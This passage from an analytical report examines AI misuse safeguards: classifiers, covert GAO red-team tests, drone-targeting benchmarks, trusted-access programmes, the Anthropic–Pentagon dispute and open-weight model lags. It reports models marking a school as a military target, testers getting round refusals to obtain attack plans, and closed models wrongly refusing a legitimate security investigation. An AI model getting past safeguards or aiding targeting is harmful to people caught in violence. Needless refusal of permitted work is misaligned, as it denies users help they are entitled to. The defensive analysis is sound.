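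The fourth layer is monitoring across sessions, in which software or an investigator reviews many conversations together. It has the best chance of catching a weapons project that someone has divided into ordinary-looking pieces. However, it often catches the project only after the model has given some of the help, and it requires storing conversations, which the chikungunya platform avoided. A hospital may have good reasons not to want records kept, but Anthropic now argues that developers must keep at least some data to provide safe access to advanced biology help.

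Bans are the last layer of safeguards. They cut off an account but can't take back what the user already has, and a determined user may return within days. They are more useful when the developer also learns from the case. Anthropic shares information with other AI companies and governments, and uses its findings to improve the earlier layers.

Safeguards multiply each other's effect only if they fail for different reasons. If a model fails to refuse 10% of harmful requests and a classifier misses 10% of those, only 1% get through. But a weapons request that looks enough like ordinary robotics may get past both, so the share that gets through could be close to 10%. Account checks and monitoring may therefore add more protection than a second classifier, because they use different evidence.

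### How the blocked area widened

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, described the danger to TIME as "uplifting a novice terrorist" (*New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic*). The biology safeguards at the time mainly blocked help with known weapons and let specialists ask about much else.

As its models improved, Anthropic extended the blocks, and by the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 they covered a wide range of dual-use biology. The wider blocks were more likely to affect honest users, because many scientists ask dual-use questions as part of their work, while few honest users need instructions for a known biological weapon.

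Anthropic extended its safeguards again after its investigators found actual misuse in the missile and drone projects. Its rules already banned weapons development at the time. In September 2026, the company announced new classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development, and cited its drone and targeting tests as evidence that such measures were necessary. On 8 October, it announced rules against using Claude to build targeting or fire-control software or to weaponise drones, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* (2026).

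Anthropic introduced its biology safeguards before there was any proof that Claude had helped make a weapon, but introduced the new weapons classifiers after a group had launched a rocket. Waiting is easier to defend when the worst case is a rocket than when it is an epidemic, and real cases give a developer good examples for designing a classifier. But by the time Anthropic banned the Yemen group, the group had simulation tools that work without Claude. None of the leading developers has a capability threshold for conventional weapons, so their policies don't require them to close such gaps in their safeguards before a release.

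### Why weapons software is hard to recognise

In the last part of an attack drone's flight, the software finds an object in the camera image, estimates how it is moving and steers towards where it will be. A filming drone that follows a cyclist does the same but keeps its distance. A delivery drone that lands on a moving boat closes the distance to zero, as the attack drone does, so the code for landing on the boat might be nearly identical to the code for hitting an armoured vehicle.

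A biology classifier can look for particular pathogens and for changes that make them more dangerous. Guidance software has fewer distinctive features, so a classifier has to rely on context. The Russian drone team's project, for example, included a detonation command and sorted targets into "enemy" and "friendly". But the Yemen group concealed what its software was for, and without that context, a request to tune an autopilot looks the same whoever sends it. Explosives are probably easier to recognise because questions about them tend to name materials and effects, although mining and demolition companies ask some of the same questions.

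Anthropic says weapons procurement is particularly hard to detect because price requests, tender documents and supplier searches are all routine office work.

A developer could block all help with guidance and control software, but this would cut off far more engineers working on farm robots, delivery drones and satellites than people building weapons. It could instead allow most of this work and rely more on account checks and monitoring, accepting that some help will reach weapons developers before anyone notices.

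### The nuclear classifier

Nuclear weapons are an easier subject to recognise because few users ask about them, but a private company doesn't know all the secrets it is supposed to protect. Anthropic therefore built its nuclear classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons.

After testing Claude in a secure environment for a year, NNSA staff gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish questions about making a weapon from questions about nuclear power, medicine or policy. Secrecy rules allowed Anthropic to use the list, and the company built a classifier from it. Because NNSA had to protect its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, they tested the classifier without sharing real data. Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts, and NNSA checked whether the classifier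 had labelled them correctly.

The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, it labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly.

If the test's only errors were missed harmful prompts, about 73% of its prompts must have been harmful (3.8% divided by 5.2%). In real traffic, nearly every conversation is harmless, so false alarms matter much more than they did in the test.

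Zero false alarms is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose the test had 500 prompts, of which about 135 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 2.2% of harmless prompts would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 135. To show that the rate is below 0.1% with the usual 95% confidence, Anthropic would need to test about 3,000 harmless prompts and get no false alarms.

### Why most alarms can be false

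Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce many false alarms for each harmful conversation caught, because harmful conversations are rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1 conversation in 100,000 is harmful and the classifier flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It would then raise about 100 false alarms per 100,000 conversations. Because it catches 94.8% of harmful conversations, it would raise about 105 false alarms for each one it catches (100 divided by 0.948).

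The next table shows how this changes with the rate of false alarms. It covers 10 million conversations, of which 100 are harmful.

| Share of harmless conversations flagged | False alarms | True alarms | False alarms for each true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 95 | 1,055 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 95 | 105 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 95 | 11 |
| 0.001% | 100 | 95 | 1 |

Even if the classifier caught every harmful conversation, a 0.1% false-alarm rate would still produce 100 false alarms for each true one. A developer that wants alarms it can trust should therefore work mainly on reducing false ones. False alarms are also easy to confuse with missed harmful conversations. Axios had to correct its article *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, which had said that the classifier mislabelled 5.2% of harmless conversations, when in fact it missed 5.2% of harmful ones. If the original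 statement had been true, there would be about 5,500 false alarms for each true one in this example.

The number of false alarms a developer can accept depends on what happens after each one. Withholding one answer from 105 innocent people to stop one dangerous request may be reasonable, but banning all 106 people would not be, so a ban needs more evidence than a single alarm.

Anthropic found this out when events in the Middle East got people talking about nuclear weapons, and its classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. If such a review cleared 99% of false alarms and kept 95% of true ones, it would cut the number of false alarms per true one in the 0.1% example from 105 to about 1.1. The share of harmful conversations caught would fall only from 94.8%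 to 90%.

The classifier has been running on part of Claude's traffic, where it flagged prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was there. That is encouraging, but those prompts were deliberately alarming. Anthropic's account does not give the false-alarm rate for real conversations, the most important number here.

### A covert test by government auditors

Developers produced most of the evidence above, but the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested the safeguards without telling the companies. It published its report, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, on 18 November 2026.

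For the tests that spring, GAO chose the four most widely used chatbots and randomly assigned two to a scenario about a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and two to a scenario about an attack on the electricity grid meant to cause economic damage. The versions were Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026). GAO kept its prompts secret and did not reveal which chatbot produced which plan.

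MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that safeguards on all four AI platforms intervened, but the investigators still got usable information from each in less than 12 hours. They consulted experts, visited sites and judged the plans "largely viable". They also found that one plan put roads in the wrong place and another overlooked high walls that would have blocked the view, according to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026).

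Anthropic didn't dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content, but objected that GAO could not measure uplift because it had no baseline for what testers could do without a model. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said this was outside the scope of its work, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). Without that comparison, the test can't show that the chatbots made an attack easier than a search engine would have, but it still shows that the safeguards failed to enforce the companies' own rules.

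OpenAI complained that the report didn't always separate ChatGPT's contributions from the investigators' own. The complaint is fair because the investigators assembled the plans partly from outside sources and their own experience. GAO also accepted that it had run too few trials to compare the four chatbots.

OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI and Anthropic all said their products had improved since the spring. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra the requests that had produced 325 earlier responses and reported more refusals and safer answers, but nobody has checked this independently. Anthropic announced its new explosives classifier months after the tests, so the results don't show how well it works.

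FedScoop reports that OpenAI counted three of ChatGPT's responses as falling short of its policies. If these were among the 325, the failure rate was below 1%, but an attacker can try many times. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tries 325 times has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once.

A user who keeps trying also leaves a record of refused prompts. One company told GAO that it had refused about a third of more than 300 prompts, or about 100. Monitoring the whole account should be much more likely to detect this pattern than checking each prompt separately. But in GAO's tests, one company suspended an investigator's account only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO couldn't tell whether they had done so for safety or by mistake.

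### Marking targets in drone images

The evaluation company Vals published its test of military targeting on 17 November 2026. Its researchers, Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov, created almost 200 drone-view pictures of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine and asked models to mark military targets. NDTV reports that Claude Fable 5.2 marked at least one target in 73% of responses and Claude Opus 5.5 in 71%. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro did so in 79%.

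GPT-6 Astra marked a target in 6% of responses, but in 92% when the researchers tried to get round its refusals, according to IBTimes UK. No classifier blocked any request. Anthropic had announced its weapons classifiers two months earlier, so either they didn't cover marking targets in pictures or they failed to detect these requests.

Vals also used satellite photographs of Minab, in southern Iran, where a primary school is next to a military compound. A US strike hit the school in February 2026. Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 22 of 32 trials, while the three OpenAI models never did. The test doesn't show that any of these models had a part in the strike.

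Training a model to recognise schools would lead it to make fewer terrible mistakes, but would also make it more useful to people who want help with targeting. A developer that doesn't want its public model to choose targets at all needs reliable refusals or a classifier, as Vals recommended.

A developer also can't assume that a new model will refuse whatever the old one refused. Claude Opus 4.5 marked at least one target in 6% of satellite responses, while Opus 5.5 did so in 92%. Over the same period, Grok's rate fell from 44% to 13%. The researchers link the change in Claude to a new document on how it should behave, published in January 2026, which they think puts less emphasis on peacefulness. That is plausible but unproven, and better vision may also explain part of the rise.

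Anthropic called the results "not acceptable", said the examples broke its rules, and said it was building more safeguards. OpenAI said it was also working on safeguards against misuse involving drones. UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets* adds that general-purpose models are still hard to use for live targeting because they respond slowly and drones carry little computing power. In the short term, Vals is more worried that people will use these models to label large amounts of combat video, then train specialised targeting software on the results. The Russian drone team had trained its image recognition on combat footage, so there is already demand for help with such labelling.

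### A benchmark for terrorist requests

Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, tested more than 130 models with hundreds of requests that someone planning an attack might make. Three in five models failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. A model failed if it gave even one complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject, or if its score for consistent refusal, weighted toward the most serious subjects, was below 90 out of 100.

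The strict pass mark makes sense because an attacker may need only one good answer. The overall failure rate is harder to interpret. Models with their safeguards removed failed every time, so the rate depends partly on how many of them the testers included. Among the other models, open-weight and closed ones scored similarly.

*Guardrails Under Test*, Tech Against Terrorism's article on the pilot run, reports that almost a third of responses gave "meaningful uplift". The benchmark measures only whether a model provides what the user requested, not whether anyone could act on the answer or find it elsewhere, so the results don't measure uplift in the usual sense.

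The benchmark costs about $500 to run, according to its founder, Adam Hadley. At that price, a developer could easily repeat it for every release and notice a change like the one Vals found in Claude.

### What blocking costs legitimate users

The FORTRESS benchmark, from the research group Scale Labs, gives each model two scores. One measures how often the model gives risky answers on national security subjects, and the other measures how often it refuses harmless questions. Lower is better on both. Without the second score, a model that refused everything would do perfectly.

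A classifier with a low average false-alarm rate can still wrongly block one group of users often. In the example with 100,000 conversations, the classifier wrongly flags only 0.1% of them. But suppose 1,000 of these conversations are about professional biology, and all 100 false alarms are among them. Biologists would then have 10% of their conversations blocked, while other users might never notice the classifier.

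Wrong refusals can also weaken defences. Hugging Face wanted AI models to help investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents. Its head of machine learning and society, Yacine Jernite, told CBS News that advanced closed models refused because they misclassified the investigation as an attack. Hugging Face used Chinese open-weight models instead.

Blocked users may take their questions to a service with weaker safeguards. The developer of the chikungunya platform built its rerouting system because its customers, academic researchers, were unhappy about Claude's blocks. An AI developer with strict safeguards can therefore lose honest customers and miss the chance to notice users who are dishonest.

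Anthropic concludes from the venom and toxin cases that a classifier can't allow all beneficial research and stop all harmful research when the two look the same. Making the classifier stricter stops more harmful research but also blocks more beneficial research. Anthropic therefore wants to combine classifiers with access for vetted users.

### Older models with lighter safeguards

Developers keep older models available because customers have built products on them. These models often have lighter safeguards, which is reasonable if tests have shown that they can't do much harm. Lighter safeguards also let researchers ask harmless questions that a stricter classifier would block.

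In the bird flu case, retiring Claude Sonnet 4 made little difference, because the researcher moved to Haiku 4.5, which was also lightly protected. So a developer has to consider every model it still offers, not just the newest. It should also retest older models from time to time, because users may find better ways to use them.

The case for lighter safeguards on older models is weaker for weapons software. Anthropic's biology tests support lighter safeguards on its 2025 models, but its published drone tests covered only newer models, so they can't show that the older ones are harmless. There is evidence that they aren't, since the Russian drone team started with an older model and Claude models from early 2026 already did fairly well in Holder's drone-control test. If a developer put new weapons classifiers only on its latest models, a group like this could keep using its older model.

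Newer models don't always have stronger safeguards. In the Vals test, Opus 4.5 was far less willing to mark targets than Opus 5.5. A developer that moved all its users to its newest model for the better classifiers could lose some of the protection provided by the older model's refusals.

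## Deciding who may receive restricted help

A vaccine laboratory and a weapons programme may need the same expert help, so a developer can't always decide from the request alone whether to answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from. The scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. If honest and dishonest users are equally likely to send a request, its wording gives no information about whether the sender is honest.

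Knowing who is asking matters more as models improve. A weak model's answers don't help legitimate or malicious users much, so refusing both or helping both does little harm. With a stronger model, refusing the legitimate user or helping the malicious one does much more. Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities they could not find anywhere else, so it launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. On 7 August 2026, it introduced a more precise classifier, which cut biology blocks by about 85% in its tests. People with everyday questions about health and biology should notice the biggest improvement. But Anthropic kept its blocks on virology, toxicology and molecular design, where a developer needs to know who is asking, so the model still wasn't usable for professional drug development.

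Trusted access gives vetted users abilities that the developer blocks for everyone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 10,000 people who want the blocked help intends harm. If the checks reject 95% of those people and 10% of honest applicants, about 1 in 180,000 approved users intends harm. But a state weapons programme may be able to apply through a real institute with real scientists, who could pass the checks as easily as honest applicants. If the checks reject only 10% of malicious applicants too, the proportion stays at 1 in 10,000, the same as with no vetting. Vetting should therefore work better against lone novices than against states.

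### What users must prove and what they get

OpenAI's cyber programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Adults can apply for Blue as individuals, while OpenAI gives Red only to approved organisations. The table shows how the tiers change what some of OpenAI's models will do.

| Model | Without approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
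| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

Users need more vetting to get the same kind of help from a stronger model. This requirement can change later, and OpenAI is working to reduce refusals for Blue users of Astra. Even Red users may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and they can't resell their access or build it into a product.

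Individuals must pass an identity check. The verification service Persona checks companies, and OpenAI then decides whether they are suitable, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*.

Anthropic's equivalent is the Cyber Verification Program. Anyone can ask Claude to review code or look for flaws in their own software, but Anthropic warns that its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis or a test of whether an attack works. Approved professionals get fewer interruptions. The programme now has three tiers. Organisations with API or Enterprise accounts can apply for any of them, while customers on other paid plans can apply only for the Defense Access tier. In a letter to a customer, posted on another company's website, Anthropic (2026) says that ransomware development will stay blocked even for approved users.

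For biology, OpenAI offers vetted organisations easier access to its general models, as well as a specialised family of models called GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable identity and employer, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The institution must have controls against misuse by its own staff and a named person who oversees access. It must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours.

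OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers of access. Discovery covers everyday work such as analysing data and planning experiments, while Research covers frontier biology and includes a newer model. OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly, although Research users get more powerful help. It may trust Research users more because it has vetted them separately. But a malicious user who passed that vetting would get a stronger model and less monitoring.

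Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. In September 2026 it was open by invitation only, according to IntuitionLabs. Anthropic also worked with the US government on access to Mythos models for life scientists, and had enrolled the first participants by August.

A check at sign-up can't show what a user does later, so records matter too. An earlier version of the Cyber Verification Program's rules required users to let Anthropic retain their data. OpenAI lets some Daybreak customers arrange for it to keep none of their data, but those who use GPT-6 Cyber this way generally need an extra safety-processing system. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announces another approach for business customers, storing the data in cloud systems they control. This protects trade secrets, but a dishonest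 customer might control the evidence of its own misuse.

### Who is left out and who gets in anyway

Large American organisations got access first. When OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind in April 2026, only enterprise customers in the US could apply, according to IT Brief UK. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) lists Amgen, Moderna and Thermo Fisher among the first. In June, OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide (Tarre, *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). But its plan for academic laboratories still covers only US universities, and Daybreak is unavailable in some regions. A five-person laboratory may also struggle to provide the oversight OpenAI requires.

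OpenAI has responded partly by reducing the cost of access. Its *Rosalind Biodefense Program* offers free use of the model for work such as disease surveillance, and its *Apply for Daybreak access credits* offers subsidies to non-profits and volunteers who maintain open-source software. Neither offer helps a laboratory that can't pass the checks. Exclusion may also push honest scientists towards resellers such as the chikungunya platform.

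Another objection is that criminals can steal an approved account. Anthropic found that one group of hackers had stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a model, and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A key with trusted access would be more useful to them.

OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to log in with a physical security key whose credentials cannot be copied. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* gave the deadline as 1 September 2026, but OpenAI later listed 1 October. A physical key protects a person's login but not an API key stored in a program. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI by default also limits API access to internet addresses the customer has listed, so a thief could not simply use a stolen API key from elsewhere.

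Neither measure stops an approved employee from misusing the model, and OpenAI can also make mistakes. It removed access from some individual Blue accounts after finding a technical fault in its verification process, which suggests it had approved some people without a proper check. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the company's checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

The companies also have wide discretion. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund whenever it thinks this is necessary for safety or its business. If an individual fails the Daybreak identity check, support staff can't overrule or explain the decision. Anthropic lets approved cyber users report wrongly blocked requests through a form. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed explanation could teach an attacker how to pass next time, but an independent reviewer could hear appeals in confidence.

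### When the customer wants a weapon

The biology and cyber programmes are for people with a peaceful or defensive purpose, but in defence engineering a genuine customer may want help building a weapon. The user behind the Chinese torpedo system probably worked with a real defence manufacturer, so proof of that work would have confirmed the user's identity without showing that Anthropic should help. An AI developer running a similar programme for defence engineering would have to decide whose weapons it was willing to work on.

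Defence contractors may join the government version of OpenAI's cyber programme, but only to support approved defensive cybersecurity work for a government. The terms, set out in *Kërko akses të besuar për sigurinë kibernetike*, the Albanian version of the application form, also forbid offensive operations and sabotage. A missile manufacturer could therefore use the programme to protect a government network, but not to design a missile.

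Armed forces can also get access by contract. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that his company was the first to supply custom models to national security customers. The contract identifies the user and sets the limits, much as an application form does in biology, and it can allow military work that the developer forbids to the public.

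### Anthropic and the Department of War

In early 2026, Anthropic was negotiating over a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported using Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and called partially autonomous weapons "vital to the defense of democracy". He refused to allow its use for mass surveillance within the US or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without any human involvement.

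The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*. It objected to Anthropic's limits on principle, and Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* summarises its position as a refusal to let private vendors dictate how it uses technology it has bought.

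If the department really wanted neither use, the two limits would have had little practical effect, but agreeing to them would have meant accepting that a supplier can set limits. Anthropic did not consider the word "lawful" enough protection. Amodei pointed out that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements without a warrant, and that AI could combine such records into a picture of anyone's life.

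He also said the department had threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove the limits. He called these threats contradictory, since one implies that Claude is dangerous and the other that it is essential. On 26 February, he refused the department's demand. The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. Anthropic filed two lawsuits.

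In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the Defense Department's supply risk designation of Anthropic in March. The military was then still using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. On 27 August, Lin ruled that the department could choose another supplier but had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising the government. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she found no reason to think Anthropic would sabotage its model, and found that the company had no hidden access to models already in national security systems.

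A federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the department on 25 September, by two votes to one. This case concerned a different law. The majority held that the label under that law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would change Claude to stop it from doing authorised work. The ruling lets the department remove Claude and forbid its contractors from using Anthropic's products in department work, but it doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

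The majority cited the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude as evidence. Other developers also train their models to refuse some requests, so the same reasoning could apply to them. Seventeen former national security officials argued in October that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes" can lead to such a label, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

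Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are not much to base a prediction on.

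### Would a better model settle the argument?

| Party and use | Reason given | Effect of a more capable and reliable model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, autonomous weapons | Models aren't reliable enough | Weakens the reason |
| Anthropic, autonomous weapons | Proper oversight and guardrails don't exist | Leaves most of it intact |
| Anthropic, mass surveillance | It is incompatible with democratic values, and the law hasn't caught up | Strengthens the reason |
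| Department of War, both uses | A vendor may not dictate lawful military use | None |

The reliability argument is temporary, because models may become reliable enough in a few years. Amodei accepts this. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and offered to work with the department to make them more reliable.

In his statement, he doesn't specify how reliable a system must be, and the answer depends on scale. If a fully autonomous system had chosen the 13,000 targets in the US campaign mentioned earlier, a 1% error rate would have meant 130 wrong strikes, and a 0.1% error rate would have meant 13. A fair test would also measure how often trained people make the same mistake. If the model made it less often, someone who objected only to the model's reliability would have to withdraw the objection.

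Models don't seem to have reached that point. In the Vals test, Claude Opus 5.5 repeatedly marked a school as a target. A military system would have more information and more checks than the test allowed, but the result still supports Amodei's caution.

Amodei's objection about oversight would hold for longer. A more accurate model might come closer to the judgment of a trained soldier, but it would not establish rules for supervising the weapon or who is responsible when the weapon kills the wrong person. But Amodei wrote only that proper guardrails "don't exist today", so this objection could also stop applying if they are developed.

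A more lasting objection is that a machine should never decide to kill a person. Someone who believes this would reject even a weapon that never made a mistake. Amodei did not argue this, but some of Anthropic's supporters have moral reasons of their own. Catholic theologians told the appeals court that the company's position conforms with Catholic teaching, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

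The department's argument was instead about whether the government or a company should set the limits on military use, which the think tank CEPA also describes as the underlying question. Better test scores can't settle that. Who sets the limits also doesn't determine how strict they will be. A government that insists on its authority could still require a human to approve every strike, and a company that wins the right to set limits could later allow fully autonomous weapons.

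Better models strengthen Anthropic's objection to surveillance, because a model that made fewer mistakes would be better at combining scattered records about a person.

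## Allowing for models that anyone can download

Classifiers, account checks and contracts work only while the developer controls the computers that run the model, and it gives up that control when it publishes the model's weights. Someone OpenAI or Anthropic turns away may get similar help from a downloaded model a few months later. The danger depends on how long downloadable models take to offer that help and how well defenders use the time.

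### Why nobody can undo a release

A person who runs a downloaded model can leave out the classifier. Monitoring and bans don't work because the developer never sees the conversations. Refusal training is part of the weights, so it comes with the download, but the user can remove it by changing them. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that this takes little expertise or money, and that thousands of versions without safeguards are already available on Hugging Face.

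A refusal rate published for an open-weight model describes only the unaltered version. Reflection AI reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. These figures matter for ordinary users, but the refusals offer little protection against a weapons developer who retrains the model first.

Closed models have weaknesses too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of general ways around the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the developer of a closed model can fix such a weakness for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can't delete the copies people already have, so it can only publish a safer version and hope they switch.

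Some people still can't afford the hardware to run these models. Beam has about 501 billion parameters, so at one byte each the weights alone take up about 500 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary laptop's memory can hold. A novice may have to use a hosted copy, where the host can add its own safeguards. A group that can rent or buy suitable machines can run its own copy.

### How many months behind

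Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, as measured by an index that combines many tests. For example, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after the closed Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5.

This lag measures how long ago closed models were at the level of current open-weight models. It doesn't show when open-weight models will match today's best closed model. The average gap was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took more than eight months to make that improvement.

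AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months in cyber ability. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. The table shows how the lag varies by test.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
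| Epoch AI, overall index | Best available | – | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, overall | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, cyber | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, 32-step network attack | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
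| AISI, 32-step network attack | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI has few simulated networks, so it considers the network attack weaker evidence than the short tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

Epoch AI had earlier estimated an overall lag of three months, so the overall gap seems to have grown slightly. But the cyber gap, which was six to ten months through most of 2025, has shrunk. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the sudden improvement it saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

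The downloadable models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full-length run on one of AISI's networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, which would make up for some of V4-Pro's weakness if the attempts failed for different reasons.

### GLM-5.2 and the missing refusals

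SaferAI, a safety non-profit, tested GLM-5.2 on cyber and biology tasks. According to The Next Web, SaferAI found the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it, so the cyber comparison between those two models must be incomplete.

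CAISI found a smaller difference. GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the US models, and it allowed requests for help developing cyberattacks. It also seemed harder to manipulate than other Chinese open-weight models. The two results are compatible because they came from different tasks. Tech Against Terrorism found little difference between open-weight and closed models on its terrorism benchmark. A user who runs GLM-5.2 on their own machine can get around its refusals.

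### Why the lag differs between weapons

The four-month lag is an average over many abilities, but a weapons project needs particular ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports a lag of about seven months for judging from photographs how far furniture assembly has progressed. Open-weight models may therefore be further behind at visual tasks than at writing code, though one test about furniture is weak evidence for that.

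The drone and targeting tests show a similar pattern. Kimi K3 was far behind Opus 5 at steering a drone into a vehicle but almost level at working out a Twitter user's city. Nobody can convert these gaps into months of lag, because Anthropic didn't run the tests on older closed models. K3 hit the parked vehicle on 15% of launches. If Opus 4.6 had done the same, K3's lag would have been about five months, but if no Claude model had scored that low since 2025, it would have been longer.

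In biology, the best available estimate is that open-weight models trail closed models by a few months in what they can answer. The lag in what people can do with those answers may be different. If a laboratory trial finds that neither kind of model helps novices much, the gap between the models hardly matters for them. A specialist who needs one correct answer may get it from an open-weight model as soon as that model can answer reliably.

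A planner should therefore estimate the lag separately for each kind of help. If nobody has measured the lag for work that is mostly coding, it is safer to assume it is short. Anthropic draws a similar conclusion from its own tests, writing that "the gap should not be mistaken for safety".

### Four to seven months to prepare

Suppose a closed model reaches a dangerous level of cyber ability in month 0, and a downloadable model reaches it between months 4 and 7. Suppose also that the closed model's developer needs a month to test it and warn defenders, who then fix 30% of the remaining vulnerable machines each month. The one-month and 30% figures are invented.

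| Month | What happens | Machines still vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closed model reaches the dangerous level | 100% |
| 1 | Developer warns defenders, who start fixing machines | 100% |
| 4 | Earliest date for a downloadable equivalent | 34% |
| 7 | Latest date for a downloadable equivalent | 12% |

If the warning came in month 0, the last two figures would be 24% and 8%. Early warning is therefore valuable, and developers have started to provide it. Anthropic, for example, kept Mythos Preview out of general release and gave it to selected organisations for defensive work.

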